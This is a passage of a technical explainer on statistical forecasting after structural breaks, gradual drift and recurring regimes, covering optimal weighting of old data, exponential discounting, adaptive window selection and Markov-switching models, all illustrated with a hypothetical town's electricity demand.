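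If the coefficient rises from 0.6 to 0.9 instead, the short sample and the old data both pull the estimate down. Even so, adding 30 old observations to ten new ones raises the average estimate from 0.51 to 0.63, because the longer sample removes more bias than the old relation introduces. But with 50 new observations, every old observation added makes the bias worse.

A less biased coefficient does not always give a better forecast. When the coefficient jumped from 0.3 to 0.9 and there were ten new observations, the typical forecast error was 1.13σ with no old data, 1.10σ with four to ten old observations, and 1.30σ with 100.

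In another experiment the mean of the series moved from 1 to 2, with σ = 1 and a coefficient of 0.9 throughout. The errors were smallest with 100 old observations, the most that Pesaran and Timmermann tried, even when there were also 100 new ones. They conclude that, for shifts of about this size, a model that uses all the data is hard to beat. This is plausible because the model's intercept, which is the mean times (1 − 0.9), moved only from 0.1 to 0.2. According to the formula for a simple mean, a forecaster should also keep all the data after a shift of 0.1σ. The experiment is a poor guide to what to do after a mean moves by many times σ.

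### Weighting old data instead of cutting them off

A window either counts an old observation as fully as a new one or ignores it. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, gave every observation its own weight and solved for the weights that minimise the MSFE. After a single shift in the mean, all old observations should have one weight and all new ones another, regardless of age:

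old: w1 = 1 / (v1 + v2 + v1 v2 λ²)

new: w2 = (1 + v1 λ²) / (v1 + v2 + v1 v2 λ²)

In these formulas, v1 is the total number of old observations and λ is Δ/σ. The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is σ²(1 + w2). The age of an old observation does not matter, because one from the day before the shift is as misleading as one from a year before. Exponential discounting, which lowers the weight steadily with age, suits gradual drift better.

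The formula also puts a price on old data. Rearranged, the MSFE is

σ² (1 + 1/(v2 + v1/(1 + v1 λ²))).

With n observations and no shift, the MSFE would be σ²(1 + 1/n), so v1 old observations are worth v1/(1 + v1 λ²) new ones. However long the record, this never exceeds 1/λ², which is 16 new observations for a shift of 0.25σ and 4 for a shift of 0.5σ. The table gives the values for 90 old observations and ten new ones, with the extra error in units of σ².

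| Shift Δ | Total weight on old data | What 90 old observations are worth, in new ones | Extra error, best weights | Extra error, best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 58% | 13.6 | 0.042 | 0.060 |
| 0.5σ | 28% | 3.8 | 0.072 | 0.090 |
| 1σ | 9% | 1.0 | 0.091 | 0.099 |
| 2σ | 2% | 0.25 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| 3.3σ (the data centre) | 1% | 0.09 | 0.099 | 0.100 |

Weights do better than a window because they spread the influence of the old data over more observations. After a shift of 0.5σ, the best window includes only two or three old observations, and their noise affects the forecast. The best weights give the old data a similar total influence but use all 90 old observations, whose noise mostly averages out.

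It is odd to assume that the forecaster knows Δ, because someone who knew that the level had risen by exactly 10 MW could add 10 MW to each old value and use all 100 days at full weight. But the formula depends only on Δ², so it also suits a forecaster who has some idea how large such shifts usually are, without knowing the direction or exact size of this one.

After more than one shift, the latest data need not get the most weight. Pesaran and colleagues give an example with 100 observations. The first 30 have a mean 0.5σ below the current one, the next 30 have a mean 1.5σ above it, and the last 40 have the current mean. Their formula gives each observation a weight of 0.0136 in the first group, 0.0046 in the second, and 0.0113 in the third. The oldest observations get the most weight because they are too low on average, which helps to offset the middle ones being too high. Choosing these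 weights requires knowing the direction of each shift, and a forecaster who knew that much could correct the old data directly.

### What it costs to estimate the shift

In practice the forecaster usually has to estimate the date of the shift with a statistical test, and then its size, which is harder. With 90 old and ten new observations, the estimate of Δ has a standard error of about 0.33σ, so a true shift of 0.25σ could easily be estimated as zero or 0.5σ. It is best to keep all 90 old observations if there was no shift, but only two or three if the shift was 0.5σ. The estimate of Δ depends on the average of the new observations, which is the same noisy average the old data was meant to improve.

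Pesaran and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy in simulations with 100 observations and a shift in the mean after the 90th. They estimated the date of the shift with Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's standard procedure, which picks the date that minimizes the sum of squared errors. The table shows each method's MSFE divided by that of a plain average of all 100 observations, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

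| Method | Δ = 0.5σ | Δ = 1σ | Δ = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights, true date and size | 0.875 | 0.592 | 0.257 |
| Best weights, estimated date and size | 1.014 | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| New data only, estimated date | 1.030 | 0.747 | 0.262 |
| Best window, estimated date and size | 0.986 | 0.722 | 0.268 |
| Robust weights, shift somewhere in the last quarter | 0.884 | 0.619 | 0.316 |
| Robust weights, shift at any date | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.662 |
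| Average over windows | 0.940 | 0.831 | 0.706 |

For a 2σ shift, the procedure finds the date so reliably that estimation adds almost no forecast error. For a 0.5σ shift, using the best weights gives slightly worse forecasts than ignoring the shift once the forecaster has to estimate the weights' inputs.

Pesaran and Timmermann had already found the same problem with their formula for the best share. In their simulations, the target depended on its own previous value and on another predictor, and the relation changed after 75 of 100 observations. When the effect of the other predictor rose from 1 to 1.5, dropping all data from before the true date of the change cut the MSFE by 25% compared with using everything. Dropping the data before an estimated date cut it by 14%, and the share formula, though optimal in theory, cut it by only 12% with estimated inputs. Averaging forecasts over many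 windows, without estimating any date, cut it by 21%.

When the effect doubled from 1 to 2, the ranking changed. Dropping the old data cut the MSFE by 63% with the true date of the shift and by 60% with the estimated date, compared with 57% for the share formula and 44% for averaging.

When only the noise changed, with its standard deviation rising from 1 to 4, dropping the data from before the estimated date of the shift raised the MSFE by 21%. The old observations were still valid and less noisy than the new ones.

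Cross-validation can choose how much old data to keep without estimating the size of the shift. Pesaran and Timmermann held back the last 25 observations, found the starting date whose data best predicted them, and forecast using the data from that date on. This worked about as well as dropping the old data when the change came halfway through the sample, but often did much worse when the change came after observation 75. The method needed 25 observations for scoring and at least ten more for estimation, so every window it could choose included at least about ten observations from before the change.

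### Protection without a date

The robust weights in the table can be computed without knowing when the shift happened or how large it was. Pesaran and colleagues average the best weights over every possible shift date, treating all dates as equally likely. In a long sample, the result hardly depends on the size of the shift, because an error in the date matters more than an error in the size. Observation t out of T gets a weight proportional to −log(1 − t/T), with log T replacing this expression for the last observation. With 100 observations, the latest ten get about 33% of the weight, compared with 10% in a plain average, and the oldest half gets about 15%.

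A forecaster who knows roughly when the shift happened can use that information to set the weights. In the simulations, knowing only that the shift lay in the last quarter of the sample was enough to come close to the true optimum at 0.5σ and 1σ. A grid operator, for example, might remember roughly when a large customer connected, and would not need a statistical test to estimate the date.

A simpler method is to make one forecast from each of many estimation windows, from very short to the full sample, and average them. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, show why this helps. Forecasts from short windows use only new data, so they are unbiased but noisy, while forecasts from long windows are steadier but biased by the old data. The average is always less biased than the forecast from the longest window.

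Averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths adds a little error if there was no shift, but can remove much more if there was one. With 100 observations, any shift coming just before the last ten, and windows of 5 to 100 observations, it raises the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) by 0.008σ² if there was no shift, compared with a plain average of all the data. It lowers the MSFE by 0.043σ² after a shift of 0.4σ and by 0.31σ² after a shift of 1σ.

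Averaging over these windows would reduce the town's shortfall only from 9 MW to about 7 MW, because the 90 old observations still get about 70% of the total weight. A forecaster who can see a 10 MW jump in the data should drop the old days instead.

Pesaran and Pick also compared averaging with using only the data after the estimated date of the shift. When 10% of the sample came after the shift, the MSFE of averaging was lower by 0.16σ² for a shift of 0.4σ and by 0.12σ² for one of 0.75σ, but higher by 0.24σ² for a shift of 1σ. The shift size above which estimating the date gives better forecasts therefore seems to be a little below one noise standard deviation, at least for this sample length and a single shift in the mean.

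### Do the gains survive in real data?

Pesaran and colleagues forecast GDP growth in nine industrial economies from the slope of the yield curve, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Earlier studies had suggested that this relation changes over time. The forecasts covered 1994 to 2009, one to four quarters ahead. Using only data after the estimated breaks raised the MSFE by 8 to 13% compared with weighting all data equally (the figures here weight countries by GDP). The best weights with estimated inputs lowered it by 5% one quarter ahead but raised it by 3 to 5% at longer horizons. Robust weights lowered it by about 10% at one and two quarters and by 3% at four. Averaging over windows changed it by less than 1% at any horizon.

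The robust weights were not the most accurate in every period. From 2001 to 2006 they raised the MSFE of the four-quarter forecasts by 32%, while averaging lowered it by about 1%. GDP was much easier to forecast in those years than during the financial crisis, so this increase has little effect on the overall figures, but a forecaster working in 2005 would have noticed it.

The reported statistical significance also needs some caution because the test treats forecast errors in different countries as independent. Most of these economies went into recession at about the same time in 2008, so the nine countries provide less evidence than nine separate experiments would.

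When Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on 20 stock index futures, averaging over windows had, on average, the lowest typical error of the methods they compared. But many of the differences were not statistically significant, because weekly returns are so noisy that almost any improvement in the estimate of their mean is hard to detect.

More recent methods set the weight on old data according to forecast performance. Lee, Parsaeian and Ullah (2022), in *Forecasting under Structural Breaks Using Improved Weighted Estimation*, give new observations a weight of 1 and old ones a weight γ between 0 and 1. To choose γ, they leave out each new observation in turn, predict it from the rest, and keep the γ with the smallest total squared error. They prove that this choice approaches the best possible one as the sample grows, if the forecaster knows the date of the shift.

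In simulations with 100 observations and an estimated shift date, the method had a lower MSFE than using only the new data. The gain was largest for small and medium shifts, and it was larger with ten predictors than with five, as the formula for regression would suggest. After large shifts, γ fell close to zero and the two methods gave nearly the same forecasts.

The simulations leave out very recent shifts. The latest shift came after observation 80, and the search for the shift date excluded the last 20 observations. A forecaster with ten days of data since the shift would have to choose γ from ten squared errors, which is a small sample. They would also have to get the shift date from another source, such as the day the data centre was connected to the grid.

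## How does gradual drift differ, and how fast should old data be discounted?

When the data centre opened in the hypothetical town, every old observation became wrong by 10 MW on the same day. Suppose instead that residents gradually switch to electric cars, so that from day 91 demand at any temperature rises by 0.1 MW a day. After 100 days it has also risen by 10 MW, but no single day separates the old relation between temperature and demand from the new one.

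### Small steps and rising probability

Read (2018), in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation*, gives a generating formula for each of the two processes that share the name "gradual drift". In incremental drift, the parameters θ of the relation move a little each period:

θ(t) = θ(t−1) + δ(t).

With the electric cars, θ is the level of demand and δ is 0.1 MW. In probabilistic drift, the mixed form, a random draw picks one of two fixed relations each period:

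θ(t) = θ_new with probability f(t), and θ_old otherwise.

Simulations often let f(t) rise along an S-shaped curve such as 1/(1 + e^(−(t−m)/s)), where m is the midpoint of the transition and s sets its length. An example in the town would be a data centre in its test phase, which draws 10 MW on some days and nothing on others. If the share of days on which it runs rises steadily from 0 to 100% over 100 days, average demand follows the same path as with the cars.

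Halfway through the change, the level is 105 MW every day with the cars, but either 100 or 110 MW with the data centre. A forecaster who doesn't know the test schedule does best to forecast 105 MW in both cases. With σ at 3 MW, the MSFE is then 9 for the cars and 9 + 5² = 34 for the data centre. At this point, observations from before the change are 5 MW off every day with the cars, but they match the level on half the days with the data centre. A forecaster who knew the schedule could use all the data centre's data by matching each observation to the days it fits.

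Probabilistic drift is easy to miss at the start because the first few cases from the new relation look like random noise (Žliobaitė, 2010, *Learning under Concept Drift: an Overview*).

Webb and colleagues mention a debate over whether the two processes differ. Under their formal definitions, a drift can be both, or either one alone. In one of their examples, card fraud changes as customers receive cards with a new kind of chip. The change is abrupt for each customer, probabilistic for a transaction picked at random, and incremental for the monthly total. Heat pumps spread in the same way. Since forecasters usually predict totals, the rest of this section deals mainly with incremental drift.

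### How the errors look over time

The table shows how far a simple average of past demand falls below the next day's level, in MW, after removing the effect of temperature. The average covers either all the data, including the 90 days before the change, or only the latest 21 days.

| Days of data since the change began | Abrupt, all data | Gradual, all data | Abrupt, 21 days | Gradual, 21 days |
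|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 13.2 | 0 | 1.1 |

After an abrupt shift, the forecast error jumps and then shrinks as new data come in. Under gradual drift, the error starts near zero and, if the forecaster keeps all the data, grows for as long as the drift lasts. Using only the last 21 days stops the growth, but the forecasts stay 1.1 MW too low because those days are on average 11 days before the day being forecast.

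A jump of 10 MW is more than three times σ and stands out at once. Gradual drift is harder to notice, because ten days in, the shortfall is only a third of σ. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts the load on cloud servers and updates itself when a detector signals drift. In a review of 20 forecasts where the network did clearly worse than a simpler method, the main problem was that the detector reacted 30 to 50 steps after a gradual drift had begun. The typical delay may be shorter, since the review covered only forecasts that had gone badly.

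The same experiments compared updates timed by the detector with about as many updates on a fixed schedule. Timing updates with the detector lowered the average absolute error by 1.2% under sudden drift and by 0.5% under gradual drift. Both gains are small, but a smaller gain under gradual drift makes sense because there is no particular moment when an update is most useful.

### Deriving the discount from a moving level

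After an abrupt shift, the best weighting gives all observations from before the shift one weight and all later observations another. Under incremental drift, an observation just outside any window of recent data is almost as informative as one just inside it, so the weights should fall smoothly with age.

The standard answer comes from the *local-level model*, in which the target is a level plus noise and the level takes a random step each period:

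y(t) = μ(t) + ε(t)

μ(t+1) = μ(t) + η(t).

The noise ε has variance σ² and the steps η have variance qσ², so q measures how fast the level moves relative to the noise. In the town, q = 0.01 would mean a typical step of 0.3 MW a day, up or down.

Let a(t) be the forecast of y(t), and let Vσ² be the variance of the gap between a(t) and the true level. When y(t) arrives, the forecaster moves the forecast part of the way towards it:

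a(t+1) = a(t) + α (y(t) − a(t)).

The remaining gap is (1 − α)(μ(t) − a(t)) − αε(t), which has variance σ²[(1 − α)²V + α²]. This is smallest at α = V/(V + 1), where it equals ασ². The level then takes another step, which adds qσ². After many periods V settles at a value that reproduces itself, V = α + q. Putting this into α = V/(V + 1) gives

α² + qα − q = 0, so α = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2.

This recursion is the simplest case of the Kalman filter. Koopman's (2016) lecture slides, *Local Level Model*, expand it into a weighted sum of past observations. Once α has settled, the newest observation has weight α, the one before it has weight α(1 − α), and one j periods before the newest has weight α(1 − α)^j. Forecasters call this exponential smoothing or exponential discounting. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (Donker van Heel and Shephard, 2025) extends it to counts,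 proportions and other non-normal data by discounting each observation's contribution to the likelihood.

For q = 0.01, α is 0.095, so an observation's weight halves about every 7 steps. For q = 0.1, α is 0.27 and the weight halves about every 2 steps. When q is small, α is close to √q, so α should roughly double if the typical drift per step doubles.

With the best discount, the MSFE is σ²/(1 − α). The table compares this with the MSFE of a plain average over the best rolling window, with the extra error again in units of σ².

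| q | α | Half-life in steps | Extra error, best discount | Best window | Extra error, best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.031 | 22 | 0.032 | 55 | 0.037 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 6.9 | 0.105 | 17 | 0.121 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 2.2 | 0.370 | 6 | 0.419 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.7 | 1.618 | 2 | 1.750 |

However long the history, it is worth only about 9.5 observations of a fixed level at q = 0.01 and 2.7 at q = 0.1.

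How much past data a forecast relies on matters more than whether it uses a discount or a window. At q = 0.01, the best window's MSFE is only 1.4% higher than the best discount's, whereas the MSFE of a plain average of 200 observations is about 50% higher.

### When the discount is wrong

A forecaster has to estimate q, which is hard to do from a short series. Koopman shows that in the local-level model the correlation between consecutive changes in the series is −1/(q + 2), which is −0.498 for q = 0.01 and −0.476 for q = 0.1. With 100 observations, the sampling error of this correlation is about 0.07, which is too large to distinguish the two values of q. Forecasters usually estimate q by maximum likelihood, which uses the whole series more efficiently.

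Discounting old data too slowly raises the error more than discounting it too fast. If the true q is 0.01 and the forecaster uses the α for 0.1, which discounts too fast, the MSFE is about 7% above the best possible. If the true q is 0.1 and the forecaster uses the α for 0.01, it is 17% above. A forecaster who is unsure of q should therefore lean towards discounting too fast.

The best weight on the newest observation is higher early in a record. With q = 0.01 and no prior knowledge of the level, it is 1 for the first observation, 0.50 for the second and 0.13 for the tenth, before it settles at 0.095. Donker van Heel and Shephard find that the weight takes longest to settle when q is very small, which is also when old data are most valuable.

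The local-level model also assumes the steps have no preferred direction. In the electric car example, demand rises by 0.1 MW every day, so a forecast with α = 0.095 trails the true level by 0.1/0.095, or about 1.05 MW, until the drift ends. The usual remedy is to add a slope that takes its own random steps, which is the basis of the widely used Holt-Winters method. This removes the lag from a steady trend, but the forecaster then has to estimate the slope from noisy data.

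Moving a forecast a fraction α of the way towards each new observation is equivalent to one step of gradient descent on the squared error. Read argues for this kind of continuous updating over the common practice of detecting drift and starting a new model. During a long drift the detector keeps triggering, and each new model starts with little data and makes noisy predictions.

### The same trade-off for any model

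The local-level model describes one particular kind of change. Learning theory makes weaker assumptions and, in exchange, gives only an upper bound on the error. For a model fitted to the latest r observations, the bound has the form

error ≤ C/√r + D(r).

C/√r is the sampling term. C is larger for more flexible models. D(r) is the drift term, the largest difference between the current distribution and any of the last r distributions. "Difference" here means how far the average loss of any model under consideration could change from one distribution to the other. If the distribution moves by at most d per step, D(r) is at most about r × d. With C = 1, the bound is 1/√r + rd, and setting its derivative to zero gives

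r = (1/(2d))^(2/3).

For d = 0.001, the best window is 500^(2/3), or about 63 observations. If the drift is eight times as fast, the window should be a quarter as long, and the bound doubles.

The constants matter in practice. For the electric cars, d is 0.1/3, or 0.033 in units of σ, and the formula gives a window of 6 days. Minimising the actual MSFE of the average gives 12 days, partly because the bound treats every observation in the window as if it were as outdated as the oldest. Both calculations have the same power of 2/3.

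More flexible models need longer training windows, which expose them to more drift. Capponi, Huang and colleagues therefore choose the model and the window together in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025). Their forecasts of returns on 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016 had an out-of-sample R² (the share of squared returns explained) of 0.049, 14% higher than the best fixed window's.

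The method's advantage was clearest in the 1990 recession, when its R² was 0.027, compared with 0.009 for the shortest fixed window and negative values for the medium and long ones. In the longer 2008 crisis, its R² was only slightly higher than that of the best long window (0.041 against 0.039). Three recessions are too few to show that the method reliably does better in downturns.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

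Forecasters rarely know d, and for a long time the theory required them to. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, found a way to choose r from the data alone. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with r = 1, the latest observation.
2. For every model under consideration, compute the average loss on the latest r observations and on the latest 2r. Find the largest gap between these two averages across all models.
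3. Compare that gap with 4S(r), where S(r) is an allowance for sampling noise that shrinks roughly as 1/√r.
4. If the gap is no larger than 4S(r), double r and return to step 2. If it is larger, or if fewer than 2r observations exist, stop and fit the model to the latest r.

The algorithm checks only whether doubling the window helps. It doesn't estimate the drift itself, which is often impossible when each distribution supplies only one observation. Doubling reduces the sampling term by a known amount, and the gap in step 2 roughly measures how much drift the older half adds. If the gap is too large to be noise, at least one distribution in the longer window must differ substantially from the current one.

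Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the smallest value of the bound over all r, apart from a very slowly growing logarithmic term. Without drift, the algorithm does nearly as well as one that uses all the data.

But the constant factor can be large. Suppose the gradual drift in the town has lasted a year, and the forecaster estimates only the level and sets S(r) to the standard error 3/√r. At r = 32, the two averages differ by about 1.6 MW, below the threshold of 2.1 MW, so the algorithm usually doubles the window. At r = 64, they differ by 3.2 MW, above the threshold of 1.5 MW, so the algorithm stops. A 64-day window trails the true level by 3.25 MW, and its typical error is about three times that of the best window, which is 12 days. The full allowance in the proof is even larger. The result is therefore more useful as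 evidence that a forecaster can do without d than as a way to choose the exact window.

Step 2 can also be difficult, because finding the largest gap across all models is computationally hard for many model classes. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) removes another restriction for the narrower problem of estimating how often each of many categories occurs. The earlier algorithm required the number of categories in advance, which a shop with a changing range of products can't provide. The new one estimates the sampling error from the data and compares each window with the shorter ones it has kept.

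### When the noise is correlated

The guarantee assumes independent observations, but observations in a time series are rarely independent. Read argues that drift itself implies dependence. A forecaster who can't observe the current relation learns about it from yesterday's outcome, so yesterday's outcome helps to predict today's. Mazzetto and Upfal can avoid this objection by treating the path of distributions as fixed but unknown and assuming only that observations are independent given that path.

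Correlated noise can make the algorithm stop too early. If the correlation from one day to the next is 0.8, the average of a long window is about three times as noisy as the algorithm assumes. In the simplified example for the town, the algorithm would then mistake noise for drift in about 6% of its comparisons between long windows. Mazzetto and Upfal note that Hanneke and Yang provided guarantees in 2019 for data that both drift and depend on their recent past. Hanneke and Yang left open how to choose the window without knowing the drift, and the 2023 algorithm answers that question only for independent data.

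*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) partly fills this gap. It sets its threshold by resampling blocks of consecutive observations, which preserves short-range correlation, but its proof for dependent data assumes no drift within the window.

*Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (Halkiewicz, 2026) allows both dependence and smooth drift, but it covers the width of forecast intervals, not model fitting. It sets the width from the m most recent forecast errors. In theory, the best m grows as T^(2/3), where T is the length of the series. This is the same power as before, because a fixed total change spread over T periods means a drift per period proportional to 1/T. Recent errors gave better intervals than the full history in 86% of comparisons, with a median improvement of 12.3% in a score that rewards narrow intervals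 and penalises misses.

Across 93 series from the M4 forecasting competition and six others, Halkiewicz estimated the power at 0.61, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.81. The interval includes 2/3 but also 1/2, the value for a level that takes random steps as in the local-level model, so the data don't show whether real drift is mostly smooth or mostly random.

### Rolling windows for economic forecasts

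Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, choose an estimation window for regressions whose coefficients change smoothly over time. Their theory covers weakly dependent data, past values of the target as predictors, and horizons longer than one step. The best window again grows as T^(2/3), but the theory does not give the multiplier, so they estimate the window from the data.

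One method first tests whether the coefficients are constant, and uses all the data if the test doesn't reject this. Otherwise, it fits a pilot regression in which each coefficient may follow a straight line over time, and uses it to estimate the coefficients at the forecast origin. It then chooses the rolling window whose forecast is closest to the pilot forecast.

One reason not to use the pilot forecast directly is that forecasts from similar straight-line regressions were less consistent than the rolling window in their simulations. The regressions did well one step ahead but often poorly two steps ahead, and their accuracy depended heavily on how the coefficients changed. The rolling window did very well under smooth change and was usually close to the best of the rival methods after a single abrupt break.

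Inoue and colleagues then forecast US output growth and inflation from 1984 to 2014 and compared their method with a fixed window of 40 quarters. For output growth, the window their method chose often reduced the square root of the MSFE by 1.3 to 7.7%, or the MSFE itself by about 3 to 15%. For inflation, their method hardly ever beat the fixed window at short horizons. They suggest this was because the inflation relation was stable, and their tests mostly support that stability. But this explanation seems incomplete, because with a stable relation the method should mostly have used all the data, which should have been somewhat more accurate than using 40 quarters.

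The method also did worse during the 2007–2009 recession, which they attribute to an outlier in the data. They also warn that one window may not suit every coefficient. In the town, the electric cars change the base level of demand but not the effect of temperature, so the forecaster would need a window of about 12 days for the base level but could estimate the temperature effect from the whole record.

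## What is old data worth when an earlier pattern returns?

Suppose the data centre in the hypothetical town shuts for 60 days and then reopens. With the temperature effect removed, demand was 110 MW while the centre ran, fell to 100 MW during the closure, and is now 110 MW again. The average of the 60 most recent days is 10 MW too low because the centre was closed. The centre was running in the 60 days before the closure, as it is now, so their average typically misses the true level by only 3/√60, or 0.39 MW.

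When an earlier pattern returns, forecasts suffer if the old days have been dropped, as is sensible after a lasting shift, or discounted, as is sensible under gradual drift. A forecaster who dropped the first running period when the centre closed has to learn the 110 MW level again. One who discounts with α = 0.095 still has those days, but together they carry only about 0.25% of the weight. An observation's relevance depends on its *regime*, meaning which of a few relations held when it occurred. Age is a clue to the regime only because neighbouring days usually share one.

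### Returns on a known date

Some patterns return on dates a forecaster knows in advance. Suppose demand in the town is 12 MW lower on Sundays. A single level fitted to all days is 1.7 MW too low from Monday to Saturday and 10.3 MW too high on Sundays, and the pattern repeats every week. Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues class a drift as periodic if it always occurs at regular intervals and irregular otherwise, so they would class the Sunday drop as periodic.

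As with Cyber Monday, this stops being drift once the day of the week is a predictor. Someone who treats Sundays as a recurring regime might keep a separate Sunday model, which would have 52 days a year from which to estimate the effect of temperature. A model with a Sunday term estimates that effect from all 365 days, and it switches at midnight without a separate step to detect the change of regime.

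Old data are especially valuable for rare dates. Ten years of records contain ten New Year's Days, enough to estimate that day's effect to within about 1 MW. The latest year alone gives an error of about 3 MW, and the 12-day window that suited the electric cars usually contains no New Year's Day. Habits on the holiday can also change, which would be real drift, but each year would provide only one new observation for detecting it.

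### Returns on an unknown date

Recessions, currency crises and epidemics recur at irregular intervals. *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) models such cases with a forecasting equation whose parameters depend on a regime that the economist doesn't observe. The regime follows a Markov process, so the probability of each regime next period depends only on the current regime. StataCorp's *Markov-switching regression in Stata* lists exchange rates, interest rates, stock returns and the incidence of infectious disease among the applications of these models.

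The lecture slides *Markov Regime Switching Models* fit a two-regime version to Hamilton's series, the quarterly growth of US gross national product (GNP). Growth averages 1.10% a quarter in one regime and −0.49% in the other, with a noise standard deviation of 0.83 points in both. The fitted transition probabilities come to roughly

- from growth: 0.91 to stay, 0.09 to enter recession
- from recession: 0.69 to stay, 0.31 to return to growth.

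The forecaster tracks one number, p, the probability that the economy is in the growth regime given all the data so far. Econometricians call this the *filtered probability*. Before the next figure arrives, the transition probabilities turn p into

q = 0.91p + 0.31(1 − p),

and the forecast is the average of the two regime means, weighted by q:

forecast = 1.10q − 0.49(1 − q).

When the figure y arrives, the forecaster compares how likely each regime was to produce it. With f₁ and f₂ for the two normal densities,

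new p = q f₁(y) / [q f₁(y) + (1 − q) f₂(y)].

The table starts with a forecaster who is 95% sure that the economy is growing, and follows three bad quarters and a good one.

| Quarter | Observed growth | q, before the figure | p, after the figure | Forecast for the next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.95 | 0.91% |
| 1 | −0.5% | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.51% |
| 2 | −0.5% | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.20% |
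| 3 | −0.5% | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.11% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.76% |

After one bad quarter, a forecaster can't be sure whether a recession has begun, because recessions are rare and the growth regime sometimes produces a bad figure too. Even a forecaster who was certain of a recession would forecast growth of about zero, since there is a 31% chance that the recession ends within the quarter. Knowing the regime also helps less at longer horizons. Being certain of growth rather than recession changes the forecast by 0.95 points one quarter ahead and by 0.21 points four quarters ahead.

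Old data help estimate the mean of each regime. Each quarter counts towards the recession mean in proportion to the probability that it belonged to a recession, so a quarter from the 1950s can count as much as one from the latest downturn. But few quarters fall in recessions, so the recession mean has a standard error of 0.34, against 0.13 for the growth mean, and is barely distinguishable from zero. The 95% interval for the probability of leaving a recession in a given quarter is about 0.12 to 0.60, which implies an average recession of anywhere from under two quarters to over eight.

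The value of old data also depends on whether the forecaster looks at the level of the series or its growth rate. Hamilton estimated that a typical recession is associated with a permanent 3% drop in the level of GNP. The growth rate returns to its old regime, but the level does not return to its old path, so a forecaster who looked for earlier regimes in the level would find poor matches.

Hamilton kept the transition probabilities constant, but EViews' *User's Guide* cites later models in which they vary over time. Such a model would help in the town if, for example, the data centre tended to close when electricity was expensive.

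### How much does remembering save?

Recognising that an earlier regime has returned takes longer when the regimes are closer together. Suppose the data centre has a 1% chance of opening or closing on any day. If demand is exactly at the new level from the day it reopens, the filtered probability of "open" rises to 72% that day and above 99% the next. If the centre drew only 1.5 MW, half the noise standard deviation, the probability would take about 16 such days to reach 50%.

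Even if a forecaster recognises the returning pattern at once, the old data prevent only the errors that relearning it would have caused. A forecaster who starts afresh when the centre reopens has an extra error of σ²/n after n days, compared with σ²/(60 + n) for one who pools the 60 stored days with the new ones. If the centre then runs for 60 days, the difference averages 0.07σ² a day, so using the stored data lowers the MSFE by about 7%. Over a year-long run the reduction is about 1%. A relation with ten coefficients takes longer to relearn, and the reduction is at least ten times as large.

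Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, prove a similar result for classification. Their classifier adapts by changing the labelled examples it receives as input, and it can store examples from earlier regimes. Under certain conditions, including that the stored examples all come from one regime, the gain from recall is the area between the accuracy with those examples and the learning curve of a classifier that starts from scratch, plus or minus a term for the first batch. In the artificial streams that were slowest to learn, recall added up to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy over discarding old examples at each detected change. On standard test streams, where about 200 examples are enough to relearn a regime, it added 0.1 points.

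The same experiments show that recall can reduce performance when segment boundaries are misplaced. In eight streams, segments of 500 examples at first lined up with the regimes, and recall gained 3.1 points. Moving the regime changes 200 examples into the segments, so that some stored segments mixed two regimes, turned this gain into a loss of 3.7 points. In 29 real streams, where the true regimes are unknown, removing the stored examples lowered performance by only 0.35 points on average, compared with 5.6 points on the artificial streams.

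An earlier regime may also return only approximately. The formula for the worth of old data after an abrupt shift, v1/(1 + v1 λ²), applies here, with λ as the gap between the stored and current regimes in units of σ. The 60 stored days are worth about four new ones if the data centre comes back drawing 11.5 MW instead of 10, and about half a day if it comes back drawing 14 MW.

### Keeping a forecaster for each regime

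Regime-switching models usually have a few parameters and a fixed number of regimes. Several machine-learning methods instead store whole forecasters and add new ones as needed. Zhan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Evolution Pool*, built theirs for settings in which privacy rules forbid keeping past observations, so old data survive only as the weights of trained models. The pool starts with one neural forecaster, trained on the first quarter of the series, and then works as follows:

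1. It summarises the latest input window by its mean and standard deviation. Zhan and colleagues call this pair a "gene".
2. It compares the summary with the one attached to each stored forecaster and picks the nearest. This is how an old forecaster comes back into use.
3. If the window's mean differs from that forecaster's mean by more than three of its standard deviations, the pool copies the forecaster and attaches the new summary to the copy. A safety period of 15 cases stops this from happening while a summary is still unsettled.
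4. Once the outcomes arrive, only the chosen forecaster learns from them, so the others keep what they learned in their own regimes. If the outcomes themselves fail the three-standard-deviation test, the pool skips the update.
5. It deletes any forecaster whose idle time exceeds 1.5 times the number of predictions it has made.

In the town, a new forecaster would replace one with a mean of 100 MW and a standard deviation of 3 MW when mean demand rose above 109 MW, so the 110 MW mean after the data centre opens would be just high enough. Detecting the change can be slow, though. If the summary covers 60 days, its mean passes 109 MW only when more than 54 of them come from after the opening. Recalling a stored forecaster takes about 30 days, when the summary's mean becomes closer to 110 MW than to 100 MW. A shorter summary reacts sooner but is noisier.

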